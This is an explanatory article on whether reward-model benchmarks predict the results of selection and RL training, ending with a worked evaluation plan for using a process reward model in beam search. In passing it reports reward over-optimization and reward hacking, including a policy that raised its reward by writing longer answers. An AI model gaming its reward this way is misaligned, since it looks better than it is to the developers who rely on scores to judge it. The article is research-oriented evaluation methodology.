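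Many studies replace human judgement with a "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But the gold model may share errors with the proxies, and the proxies then look better than they would to people. Average scores can also hide problems. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that disagreements about the highest-scoring outputs have a larger effect on training, and compares whole distributions of scores instead. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

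Finally, most studies use a single policy, although the best reward model can differ from one policy to another.

### Two studies from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model served in turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's responses. They then used each model to guide the same policy, by best-of-N and by PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method), and calculated

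$$
\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}
$$

where $J$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two are the policies that result from proxy and gold guidance. If gold guidance raises the average from 1 to 3 and proxy guidance raises it to 2.2, the share is 0.6.

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policies and scored the most accurate proxy's policy by the reciprocal of its rank (1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third). The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for picking one of nine proxies at random. Choosing by accuracy was therefore much better than guessing but often missed the best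 proxy. The ten models differed only in label noise, so the results may not apply to reward models with other kinds of fault.

The choice of test examples changed the correlation considerably. For best-of-N on maths prompts, the results had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths and 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other categories. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on maths was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers others.

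Test pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted best-of-N results well, while pairs of an excellent and a middling response were better for predicting PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to compare higher-quality responses. Taking the test responses from the policy itself didn't consistently improve the predictions. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

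Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if random noise were a reward model's only fault. Suppose that each score is the output's true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. An output that scores one point above average is then only $d$ points better than average, where $d = \sigma_q^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2)$. Their formula for accuracy simplifies to

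$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{180^\circ}
$$

At 70% accuracy, about 35% of any gain in score reflects a gain in true quality. The share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. In this model, selecting higher-scoring outputs always raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score, and accuracy alone determines how much less.

The experiments did not always fit the assumption of independent noise. True quality hardly fell with one gold model as best-of-N selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some with similar accuracy. Something other than independent noise must have caused those declines, and measuring accuracy did not detect it.

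*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead of a gold model. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), scores reward models on 12 metrics across 12 domains. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same model.

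To test the benchmark, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, using a different reward model each time. The model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three untrained models.

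The nine trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on a scale similar to Elo, and the original policy scored 1178. Even the best would win only about 55% of comparisons with the original. Four scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

Accuracy on individual human votes predicted these results best. Overall, Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the results. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any of them. Another metric compared the reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the ranking from human votes, and it had almost no predictive value. On prompts with checkable answers, AUROC and accuracy were the best predictors, and maths was the most informative domain. RewardBench scores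 correlated negatively with the results.

Nine reward models are too few to establish which metric is best. The main comparison covers 74 combinations of metric and domain, and about two would show a statistically significant positive correlation by chance even if none had any predictive value. A single reward model can also change a result a lot. The correlation between accuracy on the checkable prompts and the final scores, calculated from the published averages, is 0.60 with all nine models and 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, the best of them.

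### The same reward models in selection and training

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results in both uses. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. For best-of-16, 113 reward models chose among the same candidates on seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average results. Scores in the factuality domain were the best predictor, and those in focus and ties were weaker.

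The correlation of 0.87 is high partly because it was measured with a policy whose outputs vary a lot in quality. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, more of the candidates were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

For PPO, they trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

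| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy and its training prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6–41 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and were the best at choosing among the policy's outputs. Yet training with them barely improved the policy. The pattern was the same with a second setting of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

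Correlations calculated from these results depend heavily on which reward models they include:

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on reversed preferences | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine that match | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Including three deliberately bad reward models is enough to turn a strong negative correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results into a strong positive one. Among the nine that match, the final results differ by only 1.2 points, so a benchmark has little variation to predict. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy's best checkpoint, which can hide a later decline from over-optimization. The other benchmarks they examined, including RM-Bench and PPE, showed a similar pattern.

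Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from a model related to their own policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. The evidence for matching the base model comes from three reward models that share one base. Tulu and Llama Instruct were also both trained from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so the mismatch between them comes from later training. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a better policy than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (1204 against 1176), although only the Skywork model comes from the same family as the policy. However, that experiment used DPO, where mismatches may matter less.

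### Designing a more predictive test

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) compares test designs by how well they predict over-optimization. It recommends that the chosen and rejected responses differ as little as possible except in correctness, that each test include many comparisons across a wide range of responses, and that the responses come from a variety of models.

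A public benchmark has to serve many policies, so it makes sense to use a variety of models. A developer with one policy has more reason to test on that policy's outputs. The test should include outputs produced with the reward model's guidance, because selection and training change what the reward model has to score.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict over-optimization. Designs that predicted it extremely well were worse at predicting some other results. One possible reason is that a reward model can avoid over-optimization by giving nearly equal scores to all responses, but the policy would learn very little from those scores.

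Later studies have also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better Arena Hard results after RL, and that the reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, but the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference on coding.

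In *R-Align*, the accuracy of generative reward models on three benchmarks correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the performance of the policies they trained. On HelpSteer3, one of the three, the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, so a weak correlation is not surprising. On that benchmark, a score that also checks the reward models' reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with performance in both best-of-N and PPO than those of other benchmarks do. Both groups of researchers tested measures they had proposed, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

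### Why selection is easier to predict

In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model picks the best of four responses, and in best-of-16 sampling it picks the best of 16. The two tasks are so similar that a high correlation between their results is unsurprising. All the reward models also choose from the same candidates, so random differences between candidates can't affect the comparison.

PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, and each training run adds random variation. During a run, the policy starts to write responses that no fixed test set contains. Shang and colleagues show that wrong scores for rare responses have little effect, but only if the responses' starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An error that is harmless in best-of-16 could therefore matter in a long training run.

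This may explain why the Llama-based reward models selected well but trained badly. They might rank the policy's ordinary outputs correctly but overrate the outputs it writes later in training. Or they might give this policy's responses very similar scores, so that it learns slowly. Malik and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations, but measuring reward variance at the start of training and accuracy on the trained policy's outputs would help.

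The correlation in Frick and colleagues' study also fits this account. In their version of DPO, the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses before training begins, so its task is more like best-of-N than it is in PPO. For PPO, the evidence supports using benchmarks to rule out very bad reward models, but not to choose among decent ones.

### An evaluation plan for beam search

A developer who wants to use a process reward model (PRM) for beam search needs more direct tests. Suppose the policy writes ten-step maths solutions, and the search keeps four prefixes and tries four next steps for each. The policy then generates 16 steps per round, or 160 in total, as much text as 16 complete solutions.

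The developer collects 600 problems with known answers that were not in the PRM's training data, using 100 to choose settings and 500 for the tests. These numbers are illustrative. The table reports the amount of generation in complete solutions or the equivalent amount of text.

| Test | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 16 solutions per problem from the intended policy | Measure the base rate and coverage, and supply outputs for later tests | 8,000 solutions |
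| Rank the solutions to each problem | Check selection among finished solutions | PRM scores for the same 8,000 solutions |
| Measure TPR and FPR by step depth | Find where the PRM accepts wrong steps | Expert labels for at least 300 faulty solutions |
| Compare prefix scores with sampled success rates | Check the choice of next step | About 6,400 solutions |
| Run beam search at three budgets | Check whether more search improves true quality | 42,000 solutions |
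| Run best-of-N at the same budgets | Check whether beam search is worth using | 24,000 more solutions |

**Ranking within each problem.** The developer calculates AUROC separately for each problem and averages the results. A best-of-K curve, one of the measures in PPE, also shows how often the PRM's top choice is right as K grows from 1 to 16. If the curve rises and then falls, the PRM gives some wrong solutions very high scores. Beam search also ends by choosing among finished solutions, so a PRM that ranks them badly is a poor candidate for it.

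**Error rates by depth.** Experts mark the first wrong step in each faulty solution, and the developer groups the steps into early, middle and late. The developer chooses a score threshold using the 100 spare problems and then keeps it fixed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong steps that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct steps that do. The correct steps come from before each error and from some fully correct solutions. With 100 wrong steps in each group, the standard error of the FPR is at most 5 percentage points. Beam search doesn't use a threshold, so these rates mainly help locate weaknesses. If the FPR rises from 20% early in a solution to 60% near the end, the developer could try using beam search only for the early steps.

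To compare prefix scores with success rates, the developer runs trial searches, picks 200 rounds at different depths, and takes four candidate steps from the same prefix in each. The policy completes every candidate 16 times, which gives 12,800 completions averaging about half a solution in length. Using prefixes from real searches matters because search favours prefixes that the PRM overrates.

The developer can then compare the success rate of the PRM's choice with that of the best candidate. If they are 40% and 55%, using the PRM's choice lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. The highest of four noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the developer should use eight completions to identify the best candidate and the other eight to estimate both success rates. These completions measure how well the policy finishes solutions by itself. For a small sample, the developer should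 finish the solutions with beam search instead, to check whether later guidance changes which candidate is best.

**Quality as search grows.** The developer runs beam search with budgets equal to 4, 16 and 64 solutions per problem. To detect over-optimization, the developer plots final-answer accuracy alongside the PRM's average score for the chosen solutions. Experts should also read about 50 of the highest-scoring solutions to check the reasoning.

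The first baseline is best-of-N at equal compute, in which the same PRM chooses among 4, 16 and 64 complete solutions. A majority vote on the same samples provides a second baseline with almost no extra computation. The comparison has to include the PRM's computation. If the PRM reprocesses each prefix from the beginning, it processes 16 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 880 steps during the search, compared with 160 for best-of-16. Storing its earlier calculations removes most of this difference.

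If the two methods get different results on 20% of the 500 problems, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A lead of less than 4 points for beam search could therefore be due to chance. If the PRM ranks finished solutions well but chooses poorly among next steps, the developer can skip the two tests that need the most resources and use the PRM for best-of-N.
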